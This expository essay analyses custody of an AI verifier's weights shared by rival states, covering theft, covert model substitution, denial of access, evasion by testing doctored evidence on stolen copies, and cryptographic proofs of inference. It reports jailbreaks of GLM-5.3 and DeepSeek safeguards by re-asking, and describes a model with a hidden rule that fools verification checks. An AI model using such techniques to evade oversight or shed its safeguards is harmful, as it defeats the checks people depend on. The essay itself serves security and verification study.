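# Custody arrangements for the weights of an AI model trusted by rival states

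## What a shared AI verifier is and how its custody can fail

A shared AI verifier is an AI model that two rival states use solely to examine evidence about what each of them is doing and report whether that state is complying with an agreement. Arms control has long relied on inspectors, cameras and seals for this work. The verifier exists as a computer file, and custody means control over where that file is kept, who can run it and who can change it. One of the rivals could keep the file, a neutral party could keep it, or each rival could hold an identical copy. The two states could also encrypt the file and split the key, run the model jointly so that nobody ever has all of it, or put it inside sealed hardware. No verifier of this kind appears to be in operation, so arguments about its custody rely on analogies from cryptography, hardware security, international law and older custody failures.

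Suppose that State A and State B have signed a treaty banning certain weapons research, and each suspects the other of continuing it. They have agreed on a verifier that takes up one terabyte of storage, and a neutral party N, perhaps a third country or an international organisation, is willing to help. A and B must decide where to store the verifier.

### What is in the file

The terabyte consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. If each weight takes two bytes, one terabyte holds 500 billion of them. To answer a question, a computer turns the input into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights through many layers, and converts the result into an answer. The developer produces the weights through training, which means running an enormous amount of text through the network and repeatedly adjusting each weight in whichever direction makes the output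 slightly better. The program that runs the model is small by comparison and often public, so anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. They can also alter it by training it further on examples they choose.

Copying the weights leaves the original unchanged. A guard can detect the theft of a warhead by counting those left in the vault, but counting can't reveal that someone has copied the weights. The copy works as well as the original, and transferring a terabyte over a ten-gigabit-per-second link takes about thirteen minutes. The computer may log the access, but its administrator can usually edit the log, and removing the drive and reading it on another machine leaves no record of the access in that log.

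### A third party with no memory

A verifier is useful when the evidence is itself secret. If State A is innocent, its laboratory notebooks and purchase orders might prove it, but they would also show State B what A's scientists know and how A's companies make their products. A human inspector from N can promise silence but will still remember what they read. A model could in principle read all the documents, give a one-word answer and retain nothing.

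*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google and Google DeepMind, develops a general version of this idea. It starts from the "millionaires' problem", which the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed in 1982: two rich people want to know which of them is richer, but neither will reveal a figure to the other. If they had a friend they both trusted, each could privately tell the friend a number, and the friend could say who is richer. Cryptographers have since built protocols that replace the friend with mathematics. Those protocols work well for small, precisely defined questions but become infeasible for large, loosely defined ones, such as whether ten thousand pages of laboratory records are consistent with vaccine research. The paper proposes using a capable machine learning model as the trusted friend.

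Formally, parties P₁ to Pₙ hold private data x₁ to xₙ and want to compute y = F(x₁, …, xₙ) for an agreed function F. The answer must be correct, and no party may learn anything about another's data beyond what can be inferred from y. For A and B, the private data are their two sets of evidence, and F assesses compliance. The parties agree beforehand on the model, the prompt (the written instruction the model receives), and the limits on inputs and outputs.

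One of their examples resembles treaty verification. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data insecurely, and the company wants to protect its secrets. Both approve a model and a prompt. The model gets access to the company's code and database, but only the words YES and NO can leave the system, and both sides are notified if the answer is YES. If State B takes the regulator's place and State A takes the company's, the same arrangement becomes a shared verifier, at least on paper.

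The design depends on several conditions. The first is statelessness, which means that the model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so it cannot memorise A's evidence or treat A differently because of past dealings. However, a violation may show up only as a change over several years, and the verifier can then find it only if A submits the old evidence again with the new. Statelessness helps with custody because the weights never change in normal use, so any change to the file is suspicious.

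The researchers also require controlled information flow. Data must enter and leave by fixed routes, and users need a way to check that the right model, prompt and limits are in force. A single YES or NO carries at most one bit of information, so even a badly compromised model can leak very little in one answer. But a thousand answers can carry a thousand bits, which is a reason to limit the number of questions as well as their form.

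Shumailov and colleagues imagine, for example, a published model built directly into a chip. The users would X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, enclose it in metal to block radio signals, and cut the power between questions to wipe its memory. They concede that all their conditions are only partly achievable today, and that their guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones because they rest on how a model and its surroundings behave rather than on a mathematical proof.

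The model must also be good enough for the task. The researchers generated a thousand random graphs of 5 to 25 points and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model of the time, whether a proposed colouring in three colours gave every pair of linked points different colours. It was right 35% of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83% were valid, but it approved only 14% of the valid ones. A verifier with the same error rates would refuse to clear 86 of every 100 compliant states. The result is weak evidence about current models, which are far stronger, and a few lines of ordinary code would do this job perfectly. The model did better when it wrote such code.

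The more serious difficulty for rivals is that Shumailov and colleagues assume the environment keeps intruders away from the model and preserves its integrity. They report that there is no established standard for who should provide that environment, and they suggest a neutral host that all participants trust. That may be enough for a business and its regulator, who can both go to court. No court can compel A or B, so using the proposal to protect their secrets creates a new problem of who should have custody of the model.

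### What governments have proposed

US President Donald Trump proposed a version of this idea to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025. He said the United States would lead other countries in policing the Biological Weapons Convention, and would develop "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the purpose. Russia, often an obstructive member of the convention, called the idea "brilliant". The convention bans nearly every country from developing disease as a weapon, but has no system for checking compliance. Fluegel (2025) recounts in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the United States refused to support a verification scheme in 2001 after years of negotiation. Fluegel also reports that some specialists now doubt true verification is possible, because the equipment that makes a medicine can also make a weapon.

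A system that "everyone can trust" needs trustworthy custody as well as accurate answers, but Trump did not say who would build the system, where it would run, who could update it or whether other states could inspect it. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and neither the White House nor the State Department released a plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a commentary by someone who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years.

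Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* asks who would operate and oversee the system, and predicts that some governments would resist anything that looks like control by one country, such as the United States, or by one company. Fluegel thinks the chance to export American AI technology could keep the administration interested. That may be true, but other governments have the most reason to worry about a verifier made in America.

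The Georgetown article recommends that AI should only flag leads for human analysts and never decide who is complying, since states are unlikely to accept verdicts from a "black box". This lowers the stakes of any one output, but custody still matters because a host who can secretly alter the system can ensure that it never flags the host's own laboratories.

According to the same article, 113 of the convention's member states submitted voluntary annual reports, and 74 of them kept their reports restricted. The article concludes that a system trained only on public data would miss most of the relevant information and direct its scrutiny at the minority that chose openness. This is also a reason to want a verifier that could read the restricted reports without passing them on, provided that the 74 states trusted whoever had custody of it.

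Little has come of the proposal. On 15 December 2025 the US delegation held a lunchtime event in Geneva. Its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, listed uses for AI such as helping states fill in their reports, flagging worrying research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. According to The Trench, DiNanno mentioned verification only in his final paragraph and did not connect it to AI, and the speakers sidestepped questions about how to keep confidence in an AI-assisted system from eroding. No public US document since then seems to have named a design or a custodian.

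The convention's process moves slowly. Its working group has compliance and verification on its agenda, along with six other subjects, and must report to a review conference in 2027. After the August 2026 session it had five negotiating days left, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some technical work is happening outside the negotiations. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes early-stage research in Hamburg on monitoring industrial bioprocesses while protecting their confidential details. An AI model checks whether a bacterial strain's fingerprint differs from the expected one, a possible sign that somebody has swapped in a strain that makes a harmful agent. This is a small part of what a verifier would do, and it leaves open who would hold the model.

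Talks between the United States and China have not yet covered a shared verifier. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on AI, and Washington proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for such incidents (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI; AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) puts their next meeting in mid-December. Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's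 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

### Possessing, running and changing

Custody of the weights consists of three powers, which an agreement can give to different parties.

The power to possess means holding the weights file, and the power to run means submitting evidence and getting a verdict. The power to change covers the weights, the prompt and the limits around them, because A and B agreed to all of these together. Rewriting the prompt from "answer YES if the evidence points to a violation" to "answer YES if the evidence proves a violation beyond doubt" can turn a guilty verdict into an acquittal even though the weights stay the same.

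If N stores the encrypted weights without the key, it possesses them but can't run them or usefully alter them, though it could still corrupt or delete them. B can run the verifier without possessing it by sending evidence over a secure line and receiving a YES or NO. An engineer whom A and B jointly hire to install updates might be able to change the verifier only while representatives of both states are watching.

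The separation breaks down once somebody has the weights in readable form and enough computers, because they then hold all three powers over their own copy. This gives them no power over the official copy, whose verdicts the treaty recognises. State B could steal the weights and retrain them to always find State A guilty, but the official verdicts would not change.

### Theft

Theft means obtaining a usable copy of the weights without the agreed permission. Custodians as well as outsiders can commit it.

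If a technician at N copies the terabyte onto a portable drive when the agreement allows only one copy, this is theft, even though N was entitled to hold the file and nothing has gone missing. The technician's motive doesn't matter, so a backup that the agreement never mentioned counts even if the technician made it out of caution. The copy must be usable, however. If the file is encrypted and the technician has no key, the theft is incomplete until a key becomes available, which could be years later.

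Imitation is a harder case. A party with permission to run a model can collect its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Lim and Kok report that in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models, and that China called the charge groundless. Distillation produces different weights that behave somewhat like the original, so it falls outside the definition, but it can do some of the same harm. A verifier that answers only YES or NO gives an imitator very little to train on.

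B may never learn of a theft, because the official copy would still match its records and give the same answers. Discovery would depend on a defector, a careless thief, or a log the thief could not access. The thief can revise evidence and test it on the stolen copy until it passes, which is a large part of why the weights are worth stealing.

### Unilateral modification

Unilateral modification means that one party changes the verifier, or runs another model in its place, without the other's consent. This includes an update that N makes with only A's approval, but not one that both A and B approve.

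The second half of the definition covers a host that leaves the stored file intact but runs a different model. Suppose A hosts the verifier and B's inspectors come at noon. They compute a hash of the stored terabyte, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if any bit of the file changes, and it matches the one in the treaty. At three o'clock B submits evidence about one of A's laboratories, and A's server loads a different model, which answers NO to anything concerning that laboratory. A has modified the verifier, but B's inspection could not have caught it because the stored file never changed.

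B can detect a doctored model by comparing it with the real one, but B needs to check the model that produced the answers. It can do this through hardware that reports which model is loaded, or by running the same evidence again on a copy that A does not control. Test questions with known answers are a weaker check, because a doctored model can give the same answers as the real one about everything except the laboratory that A wants to hide.

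Rare substitutions are also harder to catch than frequent ones. Suppose A falsifies a fraction p of the answers, B re-runs k answers chosen at random, and a re-run always exposes a falsified answer. B then catches A at least once with a probability of roughly 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If A falsifies one answer in a hundred, a hundred re-runs give B a 63% chance, and three hundred give 95%. If a treaty produces only a dozen verdicts a year, B would have to re-run all of them.

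### Denial of access

Denial of access means that one party, or the state where the verifier is kept, prevents another party from using it. Clear examples are a cut cable and a data centre in N that is locked after a change of government there.

It is less clear when delay counts as denial. Suppose the treaty gives B thirty days from a suspicious event to demand an inspection, and A, as host, accepts every query from B but returns every answer on day forty. A has refused nothing, but B cannot use an answer that arrives after the deadline for acting on it, so a delay this long counts as denial, while a delay of an afternoon does not. How long is too long depends on the agreement. A clause promising an answer within 72 hours would let B show exactly when A broke it, whereas one promising only that "both parties shall have access" would leave A and B arguing about the limit.

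Withholding evidence is a different offence, which even perfect custody would not prevent. If A refuses to hand over its laboratory records, B can still use the verifier but has nothing to put into it. Perfect custody would not stop A from doctoring the records either. Doctoring is a form of evasion, which means arranging evidence so that the verifier reaches the wrong verdict.

B notices denial almost at once because no answer arrives, but B may not know the reason. Power cuts, maintenance and security reviews all look the same remotely, and a host who wants to stall can use any of them as an excuse.

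B can respond to denial, or to a modification it has proved, by protesting, retaliating or leaving the treaty. A knows this, so the prospect of exposure restrains it somewhat. That prospect is a weak deterrent to a theft that takes thirteen minutes and leaves the weights unchanged. Theft is also harder to repair. After a modification, the parties can restore the file and re-run the doubtful verdicts, and after a denial they can reopen the closed line. They cannot recall a stolen copy, so they have to prevent theft or else replace the verifier.

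## Why a capable verifier's weights are worth stealing

How much effort A and B should put into preventing theft depends on what a thief would gain. Stolen weights have two uses. The thief can put the model to work on something unrelated to the treaty, or can study it in private to learn how to fool the official copy. Most writing on AI security is about general use, and the case for worrying about it rests on four premises:

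1. Catching a state that hides its violations well takes a model near the frontier, meaning close to the most capable models of the day.
2. Ability of that kind is general, so the same model is good at other things, such as finding flaws in software.
3. The weights give a thief all of this ability, without the safeguards of a model that a company runs as a service.
4. The thief does not already have a model as good.

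If all four hold, a treaty meant to contain one dangerous technology could help to spread another.

### How good the verifier has to be

If A is cheating, it will have specialists, and probably AI models of its own, making its laboratory records look like vaccine research. The verifier may have to spot one order that makes no sense for the vaccine described in ten thousand otherwise consistent pages. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, plan for this kind of opponent, a well-resourced state trying to subvert the checks. They think a mutually trusted AI system could verify complicated claims without leaking secrets, but only given "favorable developments in AI technology", which suggests they didn't think the models of late 2024 could do this.

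The best objection to the premise is that more access can often substitute for better technology. Inspectors who can walk into a data centre and count the chips don't need chips that report their own location. Similarly, a mediocre verifier with access to every invoice and freezer inventory might outperform a highly capable one given only a summary. State A might even agree to that much access, since the verifier retains nothing.

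The objection is good when some of the extra evidence comes from sources that A can't edit, such as foreign suppliers, but much weaker when A wrote all of it. Nobody seems to have measured how capable a treaty verifier must be, so the premise is plausible but unproven.

### Whether the ability can be kept narrow

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete software attacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that the company first gave the model to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, a later model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has similar skills. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai calls these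 skills "emergent" and says they developed during post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from bulk text. If so, a verifier could pick up the same skills even if its developers cared only about laboratory records.

A and B could try to avoid this with a narrow verifier, such as the Hamburg model that checks a bacterial strain's fingerprint. A thief would gain almost nothing from stealing it. If a treaty depends on only a handful of measurements like that one, narrow models are the better choice. But a violator will look for whatever those models don't measure. Reading arbitrary documents for signs of deceit takes broad knowledge of language, science and commerce, which a narrow model lacks.

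Even a narrow model can be dangerous in its own field. A verifier that recognises weapons research must encode a good deal of knowledge about it, which is the knowledge the treaty is meant to contain.

### What the weights give that a service does not

Stealing the weights gives a permitted user far more new access with a verifier than with a chatbot. A customer of a commercial AI service can already use most of the model's abilities, except those the company blocks. State B, as a permitted user of the verifier, receives only a YES or a NO, whereas anyone who steals the weights can ask the model anything.

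A thief who has the weights needs little else to use the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), lists only two further requirements: computers to run the model, and its architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, which a thief might work out from the weights. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of a single server with eight recent AI chips. The thief also avoids the main expense, training, for which RAND cites a reported $78 million in the case of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says a thief can reuse or retrain a stolen model at "negligible marginal cost".

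The thief also escapes supervision. A company can monitor what its users ask, screen the answers and ban people, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that all of this requires control over access. The only safeguard left after a theft is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests and is therefore part of the weights. One could object that A and B should simply train the verifier to refuse everything except its job.

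The weakest objection is that refusal training would stop a thief from misusing the model. AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily, and its own testers rarely needed to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, refused a task, they asked again a few times until it complied. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, and the same techniques all failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, so the comparison is not disinterested, but it fits what AISI found with other models. A verifier's safeguards might be weaker than those of either Chinese model, because it has to analyse weapons research in detail and its developers would probably have to loosen the refusals that get in the way.

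### Rivals with models of their own

The fourth premise is the weakest, at least if the rivals are the United States and China. State B has little reason to steal a model for its general ability if its own companies have one just as good. Other thieves, such as smaller states and criminal groups, may have no laboratories, but they can use open-weight models, which anyone can download. The time open models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough upper limit on how long a newly released model is worth stealing.

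In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka measured this lag by taking each major open model's score on a general index of ability and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. By this measure, the best open model on 3 December 2026 was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

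Three months is probably too low an estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in the abilities that worry people most. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for the open models of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones.

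Even within cybersecurity, whether a model's weights are worth stealing depends on the task. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at detecting vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but only 54.4% at turning them into working attacks, against 78.0%. A thief who only wanted to find vulnerabilities could have downloaded GLM-5.3 instead of stealing Mythos 5.

### How fast the prize loses value

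If the verifier comes from a model that went public *a* months ago, and open models lag by *L* months, a thief gains a lead of about *L* − *a* months over people using open models. Treaties are slow, and if A and B take a year to choose, test and approve a verifier, then on any of the estimates above its weights would by then be worth nothing as a source of general ability.

An old verifier may also work poorly, because A can use the newest models to doctor A's records. Suppose A and B therefore replace the verifier every *T* months with the best public model available. Its weights are then better than any free model's for a fraction *L*/*T* of the time. With yearly replacement, this is a quarter of the year for general ability and a little over half for cybersecurity, taking *L* as 6.5 months for the latter. A sensible thief would strike just after an update, so security matters most in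 those months.

These figures could be too low or too high. They are too low if the verifier comes from a model that its developer has never released, because Raschka's method counts only public models and, as he notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. They would also become too low if governments stopped companies from publishing weights. But B's own unpublished models may be better than the open ones, in which case the stolen weights would be worth less to B.

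A thief with a lead of only a few months can still do lasting damage. An intruder who gets into a network during those months may stay there long after everyone else has caught up. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model, and a theft in that period would have cancelled their head start. Attackers can also exploit the short delay before a public security fix reaches users. In an experiment listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

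The weights do not, however, contain everything a thief would need to stay ahead. A later RAND report distinguishes them from the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, which are found in code, documents and people's heads. Someone who steals this year's verifier still has to work out how to build next year's model, or steal that one too.

### Stealing the weights to fool the verifier

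The other use of stolen weights is evasion. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, gives the example of a criminal who could use the weights of a bank's fraud-detection model to learn how it detects fraud and so how to get around it. The lag figures don't matter here, because the weights are useful to the criminal as long as the bank uses that model, even if better models exist.

State A has reason to steal the verifier's weights even if its own laboratories have a better model, because it can't use that model to predict exactly how the verifier will judge a particular set of records. On the official system, A gets few attempts, the other side may learn of a failure, and a single YES from the verifier could expose A's violation. A private copy removes these limits, and evidence that passes on it will probably pass on the official system under the same prompt and settings.

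Almost anyone might want to steal the verifier to use as a frontier model, but its value for that purpose would last only a few months. Only a party to the treaty, or somebody selling to one, has much reason to steal it to evade verification. A copy stays useful for evasion until A and B replace the model, which could take years.

Better training offers only limited help. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting frontier models, describes reliably detecting input designed to mislead a model as an open research problem, and the best available defences as insufficient against sophisticated attackers. That assessment concerns data entering an AI laboratory. A verifier is in a worse position because the state under suspicion supplies much of the verifier's input.

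RAND suggests adding a secret prefix to every prompt so that an outsider can't reproduce exactly what the model sees. A and B have both approved the verifier's prompt, so this would work only if someone like N chose the prefix after the evidence had been submitted. Evidence from sources other than A is a more dependable protection. Even if A's records satisfy the verifier, they must still agree with what suppliers, satellites and human inspectors report, and A can't use a copy of the weights to practise against those sources.

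### A verifier that anyone can download

Suppose A and B avoid secret weights and build the verifier from a published model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. RAND says that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public. This is plainly right for general ability, since a burglar at N's data centre would get nothing that wasn't already online. But evading the verifier becomes easier, because A can study the model without stealing it. Custody can't solve this problem because the weights are already public.

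Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China, argue that open-weight models are a promising subject for US–Chinese cooperation because researchers anywhere can inspect and test them, so neither country has to rely on "blind trust". This is slightly overstated, because although B can test a published model as much as it likes, nobody can read 500 billion numbers and be sure they contain no hidden behaviour. B may reasonably worry about a model made in A.

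As a compromise, A and B could take a published model, train it further on jointly chosen examples, and keep only the result secret. A thief would get a specialised version of a free model, useful mainly for evasion. Custody would have to withstand attempts by A and B to steal the weights, but would matter much less to the rest of the world. It isn't clear how much the secrecy would achieve, because the public original behaves similarly, and evidence that fools one version may well fool the other.

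If an open model three to seven months behind the frontier is good enough to catch violators, using it removes most of the proliferation risk and gives up little. A and B would need a secret frontier model only if they had evidence that it caught violations the open one missed.

### How hard the theft can be made

For a verifier whose weights do need protection, the usual yardstick is a scale of five security levels that RAND published in 2024. Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably stop:

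| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable states |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by those states |

RAND distinguishes SL4 from SL5 by how much priority the attacking state gives an operation. SL4 covers operations that a leading state can run more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 covers the handful it treats as top priorities. Stealing the weights of a verifier that might expose a secret weapons programme would plausibly be among that handful. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as equivalent to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and have several years and up to $1 billion to spend.

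RAND's version of SL5 keeps the stored weights on a network with no outside connection, supervises everyone who goes near them, restricts who may supply the hardware and software, and requires eight independent layers of security. The draft standard adds enclosures with physical limits on how much data can leave. A limit of one megabit per second could be very effective here, because copying our one-terabyte verifier would take 93 days instead of thirteen minutes. By then, open models would roughly have caught up with it in general ability. Some of RAND's experts objected that such limits would badly disrupt legitimate use, but a verifier that answers only YES or NO could manage with a thousandth of that rate.

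A shared verifier is thus easier to isolate than a commercial model, which has to serve customers online. But its joint owners, A and B, are also the leading suspects in any theft, which makes it harder to protect. RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief and an owner who wants to stop the theft, and it warns that protection is much harder when a country's intelligence services target organisations at home.

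In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible. Some of its experts thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operations. The task force behind the draft standard wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. However, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that the two companies were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter.

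If A and B base the verifier on a company's current model, the original stays on the company's servers even if their vault is perfect. RAND warns that a less secure copy elsewhere defeats otherwise thorough protection. B could steal the original from the company and gain the model's general ability without breaching the vault. The original would be a less exact guide to evading the verifier, provided that A and B had done the further training inside the vault and kept the result there.

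Reaching SL5 will probably take help from a government. RAND expects that companies will need their national security community, and *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility. This is reasonable advice for an American company guarding an American model. But for a verifier that A shares with B, it would put A's intelligence services in charge of protecting the weights, and those services are among the people B most wants to keep away from the weights.

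## Custody by one of the rivals

The simplest arrangement leaves the verifier with one of the two rivals. State A stores the verifier's terabyte of weights and runs it in its own data centre, while State B sends evidence over a secure line and receives a YES or a NO. State A might have custody because one of its companies built the model, or just because it has the chips.

If state A holds the weights, its engineers can copy them, retrain them or turn the server off, whatever the treaty says, and everyone in a position to catch them works for A. They can also test A's evidence on the model in private before submitting it. A can also read whatever state B submits, because it arrives on A's computers in readable form. For example, if B submitted satellite photographs of A's laboratories, A would learn how much B's satellites can see.

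B can't see theft from outside and needs no special method to notice denial, so it checks for modification by testing whether the agreed model produced the answer. Customers of commercial AI services have the same problem, and most of the techniques come from research on those services. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of such services and found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider on their own. B would therefore have to get A's cooperation written into the treaty before depending on A.

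### Committing A to one model

A commitment is a short value, such as a hash, that A computes from the weights and publishes. A can't later produce different weights that match it. The commitment should also cover the prompt and the settings. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for checking commercial services, covers the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing words with a single published identifier.

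Publishing a commitment takes almost no effort, but it proves nothing about any particular answer. It only gives B's other checks a fixed model to compare against. A could commit to a model with a hidden rule about one laboratory and then use that model faithfully for years. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving a model's answers, points out that anyone can recompute the commitment to a public model, but with secret weights the party computing it is the one the other side distrusts. Solberg's guarantees also assume that the committed weights stay within certain numerical limits, and Solberg has not yet built the one-time proof that would establish this for a secret model.

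The obvious remedy is for engineers from both states to load the agreed file onto a machine that both have inspected, compute the commitment together and then destroy the machine's storage. This would show that A committed to the agreed file, but not that the file was free of hidden behaviour. B would have to check for that beforehand, and the more freely B can examine the weights, the more easily it can steal them.

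### Questions with known answers

B can mix test cases into its real queries. It might invent a dossier that plainly describes a weapons programme and check whether the answer is YES. To avoid a diplomatic incident, B could first deposit a sealed note listing the fake dossiers, then open it after the verdict.

This takes few resources and needs little from A, but the tests have to stay secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, warns that a party that knows the tests can "teach to the test", passing them while defying their purpose. Keeping them secret is hard when A runs the machine and can read every query. The most useful test would be a fake dossier about the laboratory that B suspects, but A knows its own laboratory and can probably tell an invented purchase order from a real one. A can then let the true verifier answer the fake dossier and use the doctored model for the real one.

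Statistical tests, which compare a service's answers with those of a reference model, don't help much either. According to Song, they fail when the provider substitutes another model for 20% of queries or fewer. In a treaty with a dozen verdicts a year, 20% is two or three, and A may need to falsify only one. Known-answer tests are good at detecting a verifier that has broken or become generally worse, but they are a poor defence against a custodian who cheats once.

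### Running the query again

A stronger check is to repeat the query on a second machine and compare the results. B can't do this on its own computers, because it would need the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses small "trusted clusters" of computers that both sides can physically secure, and Harack describes a data centre that both sides oversee. A would bring the weights to such a site, the machine would check them against the commitment, and both states would watch it re-run the queries B picked.

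If the repeat is exact, it catches any change that affected the answer. But exactness takes some work, because ordinary AI chips round their arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the software, the hardware and how many queries the chip handles at once. As Solberg notes, one changed word can change every later word. A borderline dossier could therefore get a YES on one machine and a NO on another even if nobody cheated.

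A and B could fix the hardware and software in advance, or they could compare the model's internal values within a tolerance. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach, compressing those values into a small fingerprint that another machine can check. According to the abstract published by MATS, a research and mentoring programme, two words or word fragments of output were enough to tell almost perfectly whether a provider had stored the weights at a lower precision. A company would do this to cut costs. A state cheating on a treaty would more likely retrain the model on one narrow subject, and a fingerprint would reveal this only if the retraining had noticeably changed the values for the query that B chose to repeat.

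Each repeat costs about as much as the original run, plus the guarded building. If there are so few verdicts that B has to repeat them all, there is little reason to use A's machine.

### A proof that the committed model answered

Cryptography can let B check the answer without a second machine or access to the weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Here the statement is that the model matching the commitment produced this answer from this input.

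A model's calculation is a very long list of multiplications, additions and table lookups. A records every intermediate result, commits to the record and proves that each step follows from the ones before. B doesn't repeat the steps. One of the main tools for avoiding this, which Solberg uses, is the sumcheck protocol. Suppose A claims that a polynomial g in n variables, added up over all 2ⁿ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1, gives the total S. Adding the terms would take B 2ⁿ steps. Instead:

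1. A sends a polynomial g₁(X), which it says is the same sum with the first variable left open.
2. B checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = S, picks a random number r₁, and asks A to show that the rest of the sum equals g₁(r₁).
3. They repeat this for each variable. After n rounds B needs only one value of g, at a random point, which it checks against the commitment.

If S is wrong, A passes B's checks only when one of B's random numbers gives two different polynomials the same value. The chance of this is at most nd/|F|, where d is the highest power of any variable and |F| is how many numbers B can choose from. In Sable, |F| is about 2¹²⁴. In practice, a hash function supplies the random numbers, so A can produce the proof alone and B can check it later.

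Until recently, these proofs were too slow to consider. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited one system that took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word fragment that a model reads or writes) on a model with 7 billion weights. Another, zkLLM, took 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, after 986 seconds on commitments. A year later, Anthropic released FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion weights, close to our verifier's 500 billion. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

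The table gives figures for four systems. The figures for zkLLM and a faster protocol come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for FlashProve come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| System | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | Keeps the weights secret? |
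|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 s per run | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| Lightweight protocol | 7 billion | A few milliseconds | 3.4 MB | 12 ms | No, each proof includes some |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB per 1,024 tokens | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s per 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s | No, they leak gradually |

The lightweight protocol is fast because it shows B the values along a path through the network instead of proving every step. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much computing per chip as an ordinary run, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as an ordinary run, but Solberg measured this against a different baseline, so we can't use these figures to rank the two.

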